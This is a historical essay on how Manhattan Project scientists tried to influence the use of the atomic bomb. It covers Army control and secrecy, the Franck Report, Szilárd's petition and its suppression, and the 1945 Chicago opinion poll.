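# How scientists tried to control the use of what they built for the state

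## Who decides how a state's technology is used

Scientists and engineers who build weapons and other technologies for governments have often tried to limit how those governments use them. In the best-known attempt, in the summer of 1945, some of the people who had made the first atomic bombs argued against dropping them on Japanese cities without warning. Later attempts concerned the hydrogen bomb, nuclear testing, herbicides in Vietnam and missile defence, and in 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The people who make a technology, here called builders, seldom have authority over its use, but they may have leverage, meaning the ability to change what is decided.

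Scientists' influence over how a state uses their work depends heavily on who pays for it, who owns the result, who knows what about it and who gives the orders. The Manhattan Project, the secret US Army programme that ran from 1942 to 1946 and built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of scientists losing control of all four.

### From the laboratory to the Army

Just before Christmas 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium nuclei. A fission bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction in which each splitting nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium releases neutrons that split others, and the reaction grows until the material blows itself apart. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of heavy hydrogen, and needs the heat of a fission explosion to start the fusion. *The Atomic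 Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) puts the force of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, both fission weapons, at roughly 15,000 and 21,000 tons of high explosive. A hydrogen bomb can reach millions of tons.

Scientists started the American effort to build an atomic bomb and at first ran it. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, helped Albert Einstein draft the August 1939 letter that told President Franklin Roosevelt such a bomb was conceivable. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling 2010), dates the first government money, $6,000, to February 1940. University laboratories did most of the research in 1939 and 1940, funded mainly by private foundations.

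That arrangement could not continue once the work moved from research to production. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which had to be separated from the much more common uranium-238, or plutonium, which had to be made in reactors, and both required industrial-scale plants. In 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime science office, arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over construction and procurement. The proposed 1943 budget included about $54 million for the Army and about $30 million for the scientists' own section, which kept university research and pilot plants. From then on, in Gosling's judgement, scientists played a supporting role in a project the Army ran. By the end of the war the project had cost about $2.2 billion and, according to the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project*, employed more than 500,000 people.

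The state owned the technology it paid for, and leading scientists accepted this. In June 1945 the four scientists who formally advised on the bomb's use, including Compton and Lawrence, wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that "as scientific men" they had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy and no special competence in the political and military problems it raised.

The project had four main sites. At the Metallurgical Laboratory (the "Met Lab") in Chicago, physicists built the first working reactor and chemists learned to extract plutonium. The uranium separation plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the big plutonium reactors were at Hanford, Washington. J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Industrial firms built and operated the factories. The Chicago scientists learned as early as 1942 that they would have to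 hand the reactors over to a company, and Gosling records their disappointment.

In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer officer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of all of this. Groves answered to a Military Policy Committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. A Top Policy Group above the committee consisted of Bush, Harvard's president James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. Bush hoped the new committee would give scientists better access to decisions, according to the Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED*.

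Groves's own recollections suggest that it gave them little. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, he said that the committee's minutes at first recorded decisions reached at the meeting but ended up listing decisions he had already made. He had no dealings with Stimson until the autumn of 1944, but by April 1945 he was seeing him all the time. Target planning stayed in Groves's own office, and even Kenneth Nichols, the deputy who ran Oak Ridge and supervised Chicago, had no part in it. Groves was speaking twenty years later and had an interest in looking decisive, but the general pattern is clear enough. On paper, a Chicago physicist who disliked the plans for the bomb had to go through Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab, then Nichols, Groves and Stimson to reach the president.

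The U.S. Army's history of the decision to use the atomic bomb states firmly that Harry Truman, who succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945, had the final say. Truman relied on a few senior advisers and on the Interim Committee, which Stimson set up in May. The committee recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning.

### Who knew what

Groves's security officers worked by two rules, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Employees could have only the classified information their jobs required, and managers were to divide staff, where possible, into small teams that did not discuss their work with other teams. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer extended the principle to whole laboratories. Under their agreement, Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange only information that would help the work at both, and only through people named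 in the agreement. They could exchange nothing about production reactors, military weapons or the timetable. The official link between the two laboratories therefore excluded the subjects that a scientist worried about the bomb's use would have asked about.

Scientists complained loudly about these rules, mostly because they were inefficient. Szilárd told a congressional committee after the war that the bomb could have come eighteen months sooner without them. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Los Alamos was a partial exception because Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where senior staff could talk freely within the site.

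The rules also kept scientists at Los Alamos and Chicago from hearing assumptions about the bomb's use that they might have disputed. Arjun Makhijani, in *"Always" the Target?* (1995), describes a meeting of the Military Policy Committee on 5 May 1943. Those present thought the best target for the first bomb would be a Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because the Germans would be more likely to learn something from a bomb that failed to explode. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, believed until the German surrender that Germany was the first target, and was "amazed" to hear of the discussion in 1995. Makhijani concedes that the evidence is fragmentary and the talk at the meeting speculative, and it would be a stretch to call it a decision.

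Secrecy shut out politicians and military officers as well. In 1944 Truman, then a senator, wanted to investigate the project's spending, but the War Department refused. He understood the full scope of the work only on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks into his presidency, when Stimson and Groves briefed him at the White House. The Army's history also mentions a brigadier general who was intensively investigated after innocently suggesting that the Army look into atomic energy.

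### Fear of a German bomb

Many of the scientists would not have accepted these conditions for an ordinary weapon. They joined because scientists in Germany had discovered fission, and the country had first-rate physicists and was under Hitler. The refugees among them felt this danger most strongly. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the project, told Makhijani that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb: "All of our concentration was on Germany."

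In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found that the German programme had made almost no progress, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. For some of the builders this removed the reason for the work and reopened the question of what the bomb was for. Small groups at the Met Lab had begun asking it early that year. Most did not stop. Some wanted to see whether the thing would work, others thought it would save lives by ending the war with Japan, and Rotblat believed that the majority were content to let someone else decide. (That is one man's impression, published forty years later, and no one surveyed the whole project at the time.)

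Meanwhile, the money spent on the project gave officials their own reason to press on. James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation and later became Truman's secretary of state, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that a failed project would face relentless investigation. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, had said that Congress would investigate nothing if the bomb worked and nothing else if it did not.

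### Five channels

Builders who want to influence how a technology is used have five main channels, each of which depends on something the state can take away.

Official advice is the most direct way for scientists to influence how a state uses their work. An adviser sits on a committee, or has informal access to a decision-maker, and argues the case in private. This takes an invitation and usually a security clearance, the official permission to see secret information. A government can withdraw either one, or keep the adviser and ask only technical questions. It can also set up a committee for reasons that have little to do with advice. Groves later wrote that the Interim Committee served mainly to show the public that people outside the military had shared in the decision (Nuclear Museum, *The Interim Committee*, 2014).

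Scientists who have no say in how their work is used can petition the people who decide. A petition's force depends on how many scientists sign it and how much the project needs them. It also has to reach the decision-makers. In a military organisation, every officer in the chain of command can delay it, and classifying it keeps people outside from reading it.

Builders can use publicity to go around the decision-maker and appeal to voters, the press or foreign governments. They need facts they are free to disclose and an audience that cares about them. In wartime, secrecy rules make this almost impossible, because a builder who talks risks dismissal or prosecution. Some people on the Manhattan Project still talked. Aftergood (2014), citing a declassified volume of the project's own history, reports more than 1,500 leak investigations.

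Legislation means persuading lawmakers to pass a statute or refuse funding. Unlike advice, it can bind a president, but it is slow, and lawmakers can't act on a programme they don't know about. Hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress keep them from finding out, and Aftergood lists both among the practices that the Manhattan Project passed on to later secret programmes. After the war, legislation became possible again, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over from the Army.

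The last channel is refusal to work, which depends on scarcity. Fifty physicists who leave at the right moment may stop a programme, though losing one is just a nuisance. Governments can hire replacements, divide the work so that no single group is essential, and forbid those who leave to say why. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) portrays Groves as a general who knew that the scientists were crucial, but also that they were one of many components the project could not do without. A wartime state can even conscript people who leave. When investigators identified employees at the Berkeley laboratory who were passing information to the Soviet Union, the laboratory discharged them and the Army, where it could, drafted them into harmless posts under observation. This was a response to espionage, but a government could use the same power against dissent.

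The ways scientists can influence how their work is used also conflict with each other. A scientist who resigns or goes to the newspapers will probably never advise the government again, so those who hope to keep advising have a constant reason to stay quiet.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Scientists who built technology for a government have sometimes protested its use and then seen the government do roughly what they wanted. This is weak evidence that the scientists had influence, because governments change course for many reasons.

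The first question is what the builders asked for, since a request for a warning and a request for a ban can succeed or fail separately. The second is whether the request reached the person who made the decision. If it got no further than a general, nobody can know how the president would have answered it. The third is whether the decision changed, even in part, for example through a delay or a narrower target. The last and hardest is whether something else, such as cost, military failure or a move by a rival, would have produced the same change anyway. The answer to that is nearly always a judgement of probability.

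It also matters whether the builders were trying to influence the decision to build something, the decision to use it, or the rules governing it afterwards. Influence over one does not necessarily bring influence over the others. Einstein's letter concerned building, and requested government support for uranium research. The economist Alexander Sachs presented it to Roosevelt in person on 11 October 1939, and a government committee on uranium met ten days later. But progress stayed slow until the summer of 1941, when a British scientific committee reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb and that one could be ready in roughly two years. Gosling treats that report as the turning point in the American effort, and holds that no single decision created the project. The letter's own effect was therefore real but fairly small. Scientists as a group, British and American,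 had a great deal of influence over whether the bomb was built, because they knew something that officials did not and were offering something that officials wanted.

Neither advantage lasts once the weapon is nearly finished. By then officials have their own plans, and the builders must get them overturned. Stimson wrote that from 1941 to 1945 no responsible member of the government had ever suggested to him that the bomb should not be used. Historians disagree about how much Truman decided. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin see a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare, while Robert Norris calls it "a decision not to override previous plans". If Norris is right, a scientist who wanted a different outcome in the summer of 1945 had to persuade a new president to stop plans that were already under way.

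## The Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, June and July 1945

Scientists at the Met Lab made two organised attempts to change how the United States would use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck sent Washington a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan, and in July Leo Szilárd gathered signatures for a petition to Truman. There is no sign that Truman read either. Both grew out of earlier, more private approaches, which had also failed.

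### Bohr, Szilárd and Byrnes

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, took the matter to heads of government a year before anyone in Chicago did. He expected an arms race with the Soviet Union after the war, and thought the best chance of avoiding it was for Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before using it. They could then open talks on international control, under which an international authority would oversee nuclear materials and plants so that no state could build bombs alone. Bohr met Churchill, who was hostile, in May 1944, and Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic, in August. In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, where they rejected telling the world about the bomb and agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

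Bohr had better access than any of the Chicago scientists would get, but it didn't help him. Other scientists were coming to share his worry, though. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, describes how many scientists on the project stopped fearing a German bomb as the war turned and began to fear a postwar arms race instead. According to an article in the CERN Courier, Szilárd undoubtedly knew of Bohr's meetings when he tried to get his own meeting with Roosevelt.

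Szilárd had earlier held nearly the opposite view. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he wrote to Vannevar Bush in January 1944 to urge faster work on the bomb. He argued that unless the bomb was used in the war, the public would not understand its power and would not make the sacrifices that peace required. Compton would make much the same argument against Szilárd's committee in June 1945. By that spring, Szilárd had changed his mind. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that with Germany nearly beaten, it was no longer clear what the project was working for.

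In March Szilárd wrote a memorandum warning Roosevelt that a "demonstration" of atomic bombs, by which he seems to have meant any explosion that revealed them, would probably start a race with the Soviet Union. He argued that the United States would be more vulnerable in such a race than most countries because so many of its people lived in big cities. He asked whether the government should delay both the demonstration and any use against Japan until it was better placed to negotiate controls, and he proposed a small cabinet committee that would hear scientists directly. Eleanor Roosevelt gave him an appointment for 8 May. He showed the memorandum to Compton, expecting a scolding for going outside the chain of command, but Compton said he hoped the president would read it. Five minutes after Szilárd got back to his office, Compton's assistant came to tell him that Roosevelt had died.

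Szilárd knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt, but nobody who could reach Truman. He reasoned that the Manhattan Project was so large that it must employ someone from Kansas City, in Truman's home state, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary sent him on to James Byrnes, who held no office at the time. In late May Szilárd took the overnight train to Spartanburg, South Carolina, to see Byrnes, along with Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's associate director, and the chemist Harold Urey.

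The only detailed account of the talk used here is Szilárd's, taped about fifteen years later, so the wording may not be exact. Szilárd said that using the bomb on Japan might soon make the Soviet Union an atomic power. Byrnes answered, "General Groves tells me there is no uranium in Russia." Szilárd replied that so vast a country must have low-grade ores, which would be good enough for atomic energy. He then argued against even testing the bomb before the government had a policy for what came after. Byrnes said that the project had cost two billion dollars, and asked how anyone would get Congress to pay for more research without results to show. Byrnes also thought that the Soviet Union might be more manageable if American military power impressed it, and reminded Szilárd that he came from Hungary and would not want Soviet troops to stay there. Szilárd was, in his word, flabbergasted. He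 was worried about the destruction of both the United States and the Soviet Union, and did not want to discuss Hungary.

Szilárd later gave Byrnes some credit. He came to think that keeping the bomb secret while the government worked out a policy would have served no purpose, because governments do not make policy until they are under pressure. This was a large concession, since delay had been the main practical proposal in his memorandum.

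On the way home, Szilárd stopped in Washington and told Oppenheimer that bombing Japanese cities would be a serious mistake. Oppenheimer disagreed, but he wanted to tell the Russians beforehand and suggested that they would then understand the bombing. "They'll understand it only too well," Szilárd answered.

### What the Franck Report argued

Szilárd found Chicago in an uproar. Groves had summoned Bartky and told him that Szilárd had committed a grave breach of security by handing Byrnes a secret document. In Szilárd's telling, Compton set up a committee under Franck to calm things down and formalize the discussion. According to the Department of Energy, the committee was set up because scientists at the Met Lab wanted a second opinion after Compton briefed them on 2 June about the Interim Committee's conclusions. Both explanations may well be true. In either case, the Franck Report was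 official advice, written with the director's knowledge for the Interim Committee, which Stimson had appointed.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues finished *The Franck Report* on 11 June 1945. The committee's seven members included the chemist Glenn Seaborg, Szilárd, and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the text. Rabinowitch later credited Franck and Szilárd with the report's emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan. The members disclaimed any authority on national policy, but felt obliged to speak because they were a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind.

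The Franck Report argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most. The British already knew nearly everything except some engineering processes. French physicists would catch up quickly on the basic science, and the Russians had understood the essentials in 1940. Cornering the world's uranium would not work either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very likely had large deposits. American industry could produce more and better bombs, but a rival with fewer would still be tempted to strike first, because nuclear war gave the attacker a greater advantage than any other kind of war. The committee estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, a little over four years later. Szilárd recalled that Conant, Bush and Compton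 had all guessed about fifteen years.

If the monopoly could not last, safety depended on an agreement to control the weapon, and the committee thought that only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way. It therefore cared greatly about how the world would first learn of the bomb. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would find it very hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used, and which Americans in recent polls did not want used even to shorten the Pacific war. It also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's resistance, since ordinary bombing would already have reduced Tokyo, Osaka and other large cities to ashes. The loss of confidence abroad might therefore outweigh the American lives saved.

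The committee then argued that early use was an even worse idea if international control was hopeless. The arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the bomb was first revealed, and the United States had reason to delay revealing it. Its existing plants depended on scarce uranium-235 or on plutonium made from it. Methods under development would turn common uranium and thorium into bomb material and could provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, it was better to leave rivals without definite knowledge that the bomb worked.

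The Franck Report argues, in effect, that a surprise attack on Japan was the worse choice whether or not international control was achievable, which decision theorists call a dominance argument. This is clever because readers don't have to decide whether the Russians would ever agree. But it holds only if the committee had considered everything that mattered in each case. Someone who thought that a surprise attack would save a very large number of lives, or that only a destroyed city would frighten governments into accepting control, could accept most of the premises and still reject the conclusion.

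The Franck Report's recommendation of a demonstration was more conditional than its reputation suggests, as it applied only if international control looked achievable. If control did not look achievable, the committee thought even an early demonstration might be against American interests, because a test in the desert would start an arms race just as bombing a city would. But the committee also thought that without a demonstration, the public might not support further work, secrets might leak, and other nations might come to distrust a weapon developed covertly.

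The Franck Report proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations, which in June 1945 meant the wartime alliance then drafting its charter in San Francisco. America could then say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The committee wanted the demonstration chiefly as proof of good faith to the governments that would have to sign a treaty. If the United Nations and American opinion approved, the United States could afterwards use the bomb on Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or at least to evacuate a certain region. Many later discussions treat the proposal as a plan to scare Tokyo into surrender, and judged that way it looks weak.

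### The reply from Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that an aide falsely told him Stimson was out of town, and that Franck had to leave the report with an assistant. Whether Stimson ever read it is uncertain. Rabinowitch remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". He said one could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody, but no reaction ever came back.

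Compton had attached a cover note complaining that the committee had left out "the probable net saving of many lives" and the danger that, unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. His first complaint is only partly fair. The report concedes that sudden use might save American lives, though it suggests that the loss of confidence abroad may outweigh this, and it counts American lives saved in the future among the benefits of waiting. But it never estimates how many lives were at stake or mentions the Japanese who would die if the war went on. The second complaint repeats what Szilárd had told Bush in January 1944. A demonstration before the United Nations would have given some warning, but photographs of a crater would probably have impressed people less than Hiroshima did.

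By this time the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb without warning. On 16 June its Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi, addressed the question of a demonstration in the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). The panel reported that their colleagues disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would harm the American position in later negotiations. Others stressed the chance to save American lives and believed that use would improve international prospects. The panel was closer to the second view and wrote that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

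The panel thus judged a demonstration by whether it would make Japan surrender, which was not the main reason Franck's committee had proposed it. The panel summarised the committee's argument about trust fairly in one sentence but did not rebut it. It also saw a role for diplomacy. Its first recommendation was to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China, before using the bomb, that the work was well advanced and might yield a weapon in this war, and to invite suggestions for cooperation. This was much of what Bohr had wanted.

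The panel closed by disclaiming "proprietary rights" and political competence, which reads oddly after a page of advice on foreign relations and the conduct of the war. Franck's group had been nearly as modest about its authority but had drawn the opposite conclusion. The two documents did not have equal standing, because Stimson's committee had asked for the panel's opinion, and that opinion agreed with what the committee had already decided.

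### What the censors took out

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Manhattan Project to declassify the Franck Report, hoping to show the public that scientists had foreseen the political problems before Hiroshima. The project agreed on the condition that eight changes be made, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed a cut version that May. Wellerstein (2012) compared the versions in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

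Some changes had a plausible security motive. The censor struck out mentions of thorium, probably because Groves was secretly trying to buy up the world's supply. The Franck Report had called the weapon a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, and the censor changed "million" to "thousand", perhaps because the larger figure hinted at the hydrogen bomb. Other changes were plainly political. The censor cut the statements that the way the world first learned of the bomb was of "great, perhaps fateful importance" and that surprise use might destroy all chance of an agreement. The censor also reworded a remark that the decision should not rest with "military tacticians alone", so that it referred to considerations of tactics instead.

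One more sentence, after the passage on the fear of a German bomb, was covered with heavy ink and a row of typed x's. Wellerstein found an original in the National Archives in 2014 and worked out that the Franck Report had expressed the fear that "early unannounced use might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". He is sure of every word but "nascent". As he notes, the sentence had no bearing on security after the war. The cuts came too late to affect the decision about Japan, but they removed the report's bluntest statements of why surprise use was a mistake from the first version to reach a wide public.

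### Two drafts of a petition

By early July Szilárd thought that nobody could persuade the government not to use the bomb on Japanese cities. He guessed that the first test was near when the Army stopped Chicago from telephoning Los Alamos. The Franck Report had argued from expediency and failed, so he decided that scientists should put a moral objection on record, whatever came of it. He explained this in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which he circulated with the petition. He wrote that Americans were inclined to blame individual Germans for not protesting against their government's acts, although those Germans would have risked their lives and liberty by doing so, and that the scientists risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge.

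The first draft is dated 3 July. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945) called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned. It asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed. Szilárd remembered that they included all the leading physicists and many of the leading biologists but hardly any chemists, so he went to the chemistry department to find out why. The chemists told him that the only question was whether fewer people would die if the bomb were used than if the war continued without it. He found this disturbing and said it reminded him of how people had reasoned in Germany, but the question was reasonable and his petition did not try to answer it.

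Others told him they would sign something milder. The second version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test in New Mexico. The changes are larger than they look at first:

| | 3 July | 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Request | No use in the present phase of the war | No use unless Japan knows the detailed public terms and has refused to surrender |
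| If Japan still refuses | The United States might have to re-examine its position | The United States might find itself forced to use the bomb; the president should weigh the moral responsibilities first |
| Air raids on Japanese cities | Condemned as growing ruthlessness | Not mentioned |
| Postwar danger | A precedent that could open "an era of devastation" | The same, plus the danger of rival powers holding bombs without controls, and an American "obligation of restraint" |

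Szilárd's 3 July draft opposed using the bomb but left open a possible exception, since its body already contained the condition about published terms. The revision moved that condition into the request itself, which now permitted use with conditions. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) goes too far in describing his original demand as a plea to avoid the bomb at all costs.

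Neither draft asked for a demonstration. The final one asked for something the government nearly did anyway. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published terms for Japan in the Potsdam Declaration, and the Japanese government did not accept them. The declaration did not mention an atomic bomb and left the emperor's future unclear, so it is debatable whether it gave the terms "in detail". Still, a president who had read the petition could plausibly have claimed that he had met its first condition. The second asked him only to consider the moral questions before deciding. In gaining signatures, Szilárd had given up most of the demands that would have forced a change of plan.

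The milder wording did not gain Szilárd very many signatures. Seventy people signed, including Szilárd. (Other counts run from 67 to 69; the receipt with Szilárd's copy of the petition mentions 67 scientists.) About a quarter of the seventy had job titles in chemistry, so the milder wording may have won over part of the chemistry department. The physicist Eugene Wigner and Bartky signed, but many others were research assistants, technicians and junior staff. Of the seven members of the Franck committee, only Szilárd and the physician J. J. Nickson appear on the list. Franck had told Szilárd that he agreed with the petition and would sign if it went to the president through official channels. Szilárd agreed to use those channels, but Franck's name is not on the list.

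### Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and General Groves

Wigner carried the petition to Oak Ridge, where people drew up their own versions. Howard Gest, who signed there, went through the original sheets in the National Archives decades later. His *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* reports 67 names under a text from the Clinton Laboratories, the research site at Oak Ridge. This text asked the government to describe the weapon's powers, demonstrate them, and give Japan time to consider before any unrestricted use. Szilárd's petition had not asked for a demonstration. On 13 July, 18 people signed another version, which called for convincing warnings of a new weapon and for sharing responsibility with the allies. Including the Chicago sheets, Gest counted about 152 signers.

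Opinion at Oak Ridge was divided. A counter-petition argued that soldiers were part of the nation too, and that if the weapon could save even a handful of American lives, the country should use it now. It also complained that Szilárd's petition had endangered the project's security. The Army evidently agreed, since officers stopped Szilárd's petition at Oak Ridge on the ground that it implied a usable bomb existed.

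The petition failed at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, considered collecting signatures and consulted Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure of that kind. Teller later said he was ashamed that he had let Oppenheimer dissuade him. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who saw evidence that Teller had never really disagreed with Oppenheimer on the matter, so the shame may be partly hindsight. Signatures from Los Alamos would have counted most because its scientists were finishing the weapon, whereas the Met Lab's main work was done by 1945 and Groves could risk annoying its staff. Secrecy also limited opposition, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History points out, because many workers on the project did not know that they were making a bomb and could hardly object to its use.

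Szilárd was a poor messenger to Groves, who distrusted him. In October 1942 Groves had drafted a letter to the attorney general that called Szilárd an "enemy alien" and proposed interning him for the rest of the war. Only a hasty telegram from Compton kept Groves from sending it, and he had Szilárd followed instead. When security officers suggested ending the surveillance in June 1943, Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", reasoning that one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass vital information. The Department of Energy attributes his hostility to Szilárd's open contempt for compartmentalisation and belief that scientists should run the project. Groves also wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, to find out whether Szilárd had told the British anything secret, but nothing came of it.

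### The Chicago poll

While Szilárd was revising his petition, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the Met Lab under him, to find out what the scientists thought. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) describes the method. Daniels took copies of the questions, marked secret, to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some members of their groups. Each person put the number of the option they preferred in an envelope. Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted.

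A widely used transcription dates the vote to Thursday, 18 July, but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Ptak (2008) puts the vote before the test of 16 July, which would make the date Thursday, 12 July. If that is right, the voters did not yet know that the bomb worked.

The question, as quoted in FPIF's *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*, concerned "any new weapons" and their use in the Japanese war. The 150 votes fell as follows:

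| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the weapon publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
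| 5. Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have added these figures correctly, but in whatever way suited them. The first three options allow military use, so 131 voters, or 87%, were prepared to accept it in some circumstances. Options 2 to 4 begin with a demonstration, so 124 voters, or 83%, wanted some kind of demonstration. Colonel Nichols added the first two options and reported that 61% favored using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". In 1960, *U.S. News and World Report* added the second and third and found that 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance to surrender before the bomb was used in combat.

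The option that drew the most votes called for a "military demonstration", an ambiguous phrase. It could mean exploding a bomb over Japan where the enemy's leaders would see it and few people would die, or dropping one on a real military target and then pausing. Someone who took the second reading could regard Hiroshima as the demonstration and object only that the bombing of Nagasaki, three days later, came too soon. The ballot's wording somewhat favours the second reading. It calls the demonstrations in options 3 and 4 "experimental", which suggests that a military one was something else, and it refers to "full use" afterwards, as though the demonstration were a partial use.

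Compton's comment to Nichols on 24 July that he also preferred the military demonstration supports the same reading. Five weeks earlier he had joined the panel in finding "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Unless he had changed his mind, he must have thought that a military demonstration was a kind of direct military use. His comment doesn't show how the 69 people who voted for the option understood it, since they submitted only a number.

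Only 19 of the 150 people polled ruled out military use, so outright opposition was a small minority even at the site where dissent was strongest. Just 23 wanted military effectiveness alone to decide how the bomb was used. Most wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender after a first display of the bomb and before its full use, but the government's plans included no such pause.

### How the petition reached a file

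Szilárd wanted to get the petition to the White House himself, because he suspected the Army would hold it back until the war was over. Franck and others insisted on the regular channels, and Szilárd agreed, which he later regretted. On 19 July he gave it to Compton in an envelope addressed to the president and asked that only someone authorised to open the president's mail open it. Compton passed it to Nichols on 24 July with the poll results and urged him to act quickly.

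Nichols sent the papers on to Groves the next day. In his covering letter, which Gest quotes, he recommended forwarding them to Truman "with the proper comments". He did not expect the petition to change anything, but he thought that forwarding it would make the scientists easier to control by encouraging them to keep their political ideas within proper channels. He also assured Groves that the papers taken together supported the existing plans. He cited the poll, taken within the previous two weeks, as evidence, which he could do because the term "military demonstration" was ambiguous.

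Groves kept the papers until 1 August, when a messenger took them to Stimson's office. Truman was in Potsdam, about to sail home. Accounts of Stimson's whereabouts conflict, and Gest says both that he was still in Europe and that he had been back since 30 July. Stimson's assistant George Harrison put the petition in the secret file, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima.

In May 1946 R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, wrote a memorandum explaining why the petition had not been sent to the president. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question of use, that the scientists had had adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the president was out of the country. Arneson described the petition as urging that the bomb "not be used in the present war". Gest calls this a blatant distortion, with reason,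 since the petition had asked for conditions on use. Arneson's point about the panel is also weak. Franck's committee had existed because Chicago scientists thought the panel did not represent them, and the panel had then advised against what that committee proposed.

After Hiroshima, Szilárd told the Army that he would treat the petition as declassified, and he informed the White House that he meant to publish it. Groves had it classified again. Szilárd asked for a written reason and received a three-page letter, stamped secret, from an intelligence officer who could only guess at Groves's reasons. The officer supposed that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project that might have slowed the work.

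The National Archives file contains two later lists that mark each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and, for many, give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the documents, thinks that officials drew up the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but the lists have no stated purpose. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few signers went on working on weapons after the war, because many could not get a clearance and others did not want the work. Szilárd applied to the new Argonne National Laboratory to study peaceful uses of atomic energy. The laboratory turned him down, largely because of Groves, and he became a biologist. The declassification stamp on his copy of the petition is dated 23 July 1957.

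## Whether the scientists could have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The Franck Report reached Washington eleven days after a government committee had recommended bombing Japan without warning, and Szilárd's petition reached Stimson's office a week after the Army had issued the order to bomb. Whether the scientists could have changed the outcome depends partly on what officials had left undecided by those dates and partly on whether anyone with authority was willing to reconsider.

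### Which choices were still open

The Army was preparing to bomb Japan well before the Chicago scientists organised. By the end of 1944, according to the U.S. Army's history, planners had a list of possible Japanese targets and a B-29 squadron was in training. In his report for Truman's briefing in April 1945, which is among the documents collected by Burr, Groves wrote that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan" and that the first bomb should be ready around 1 August.

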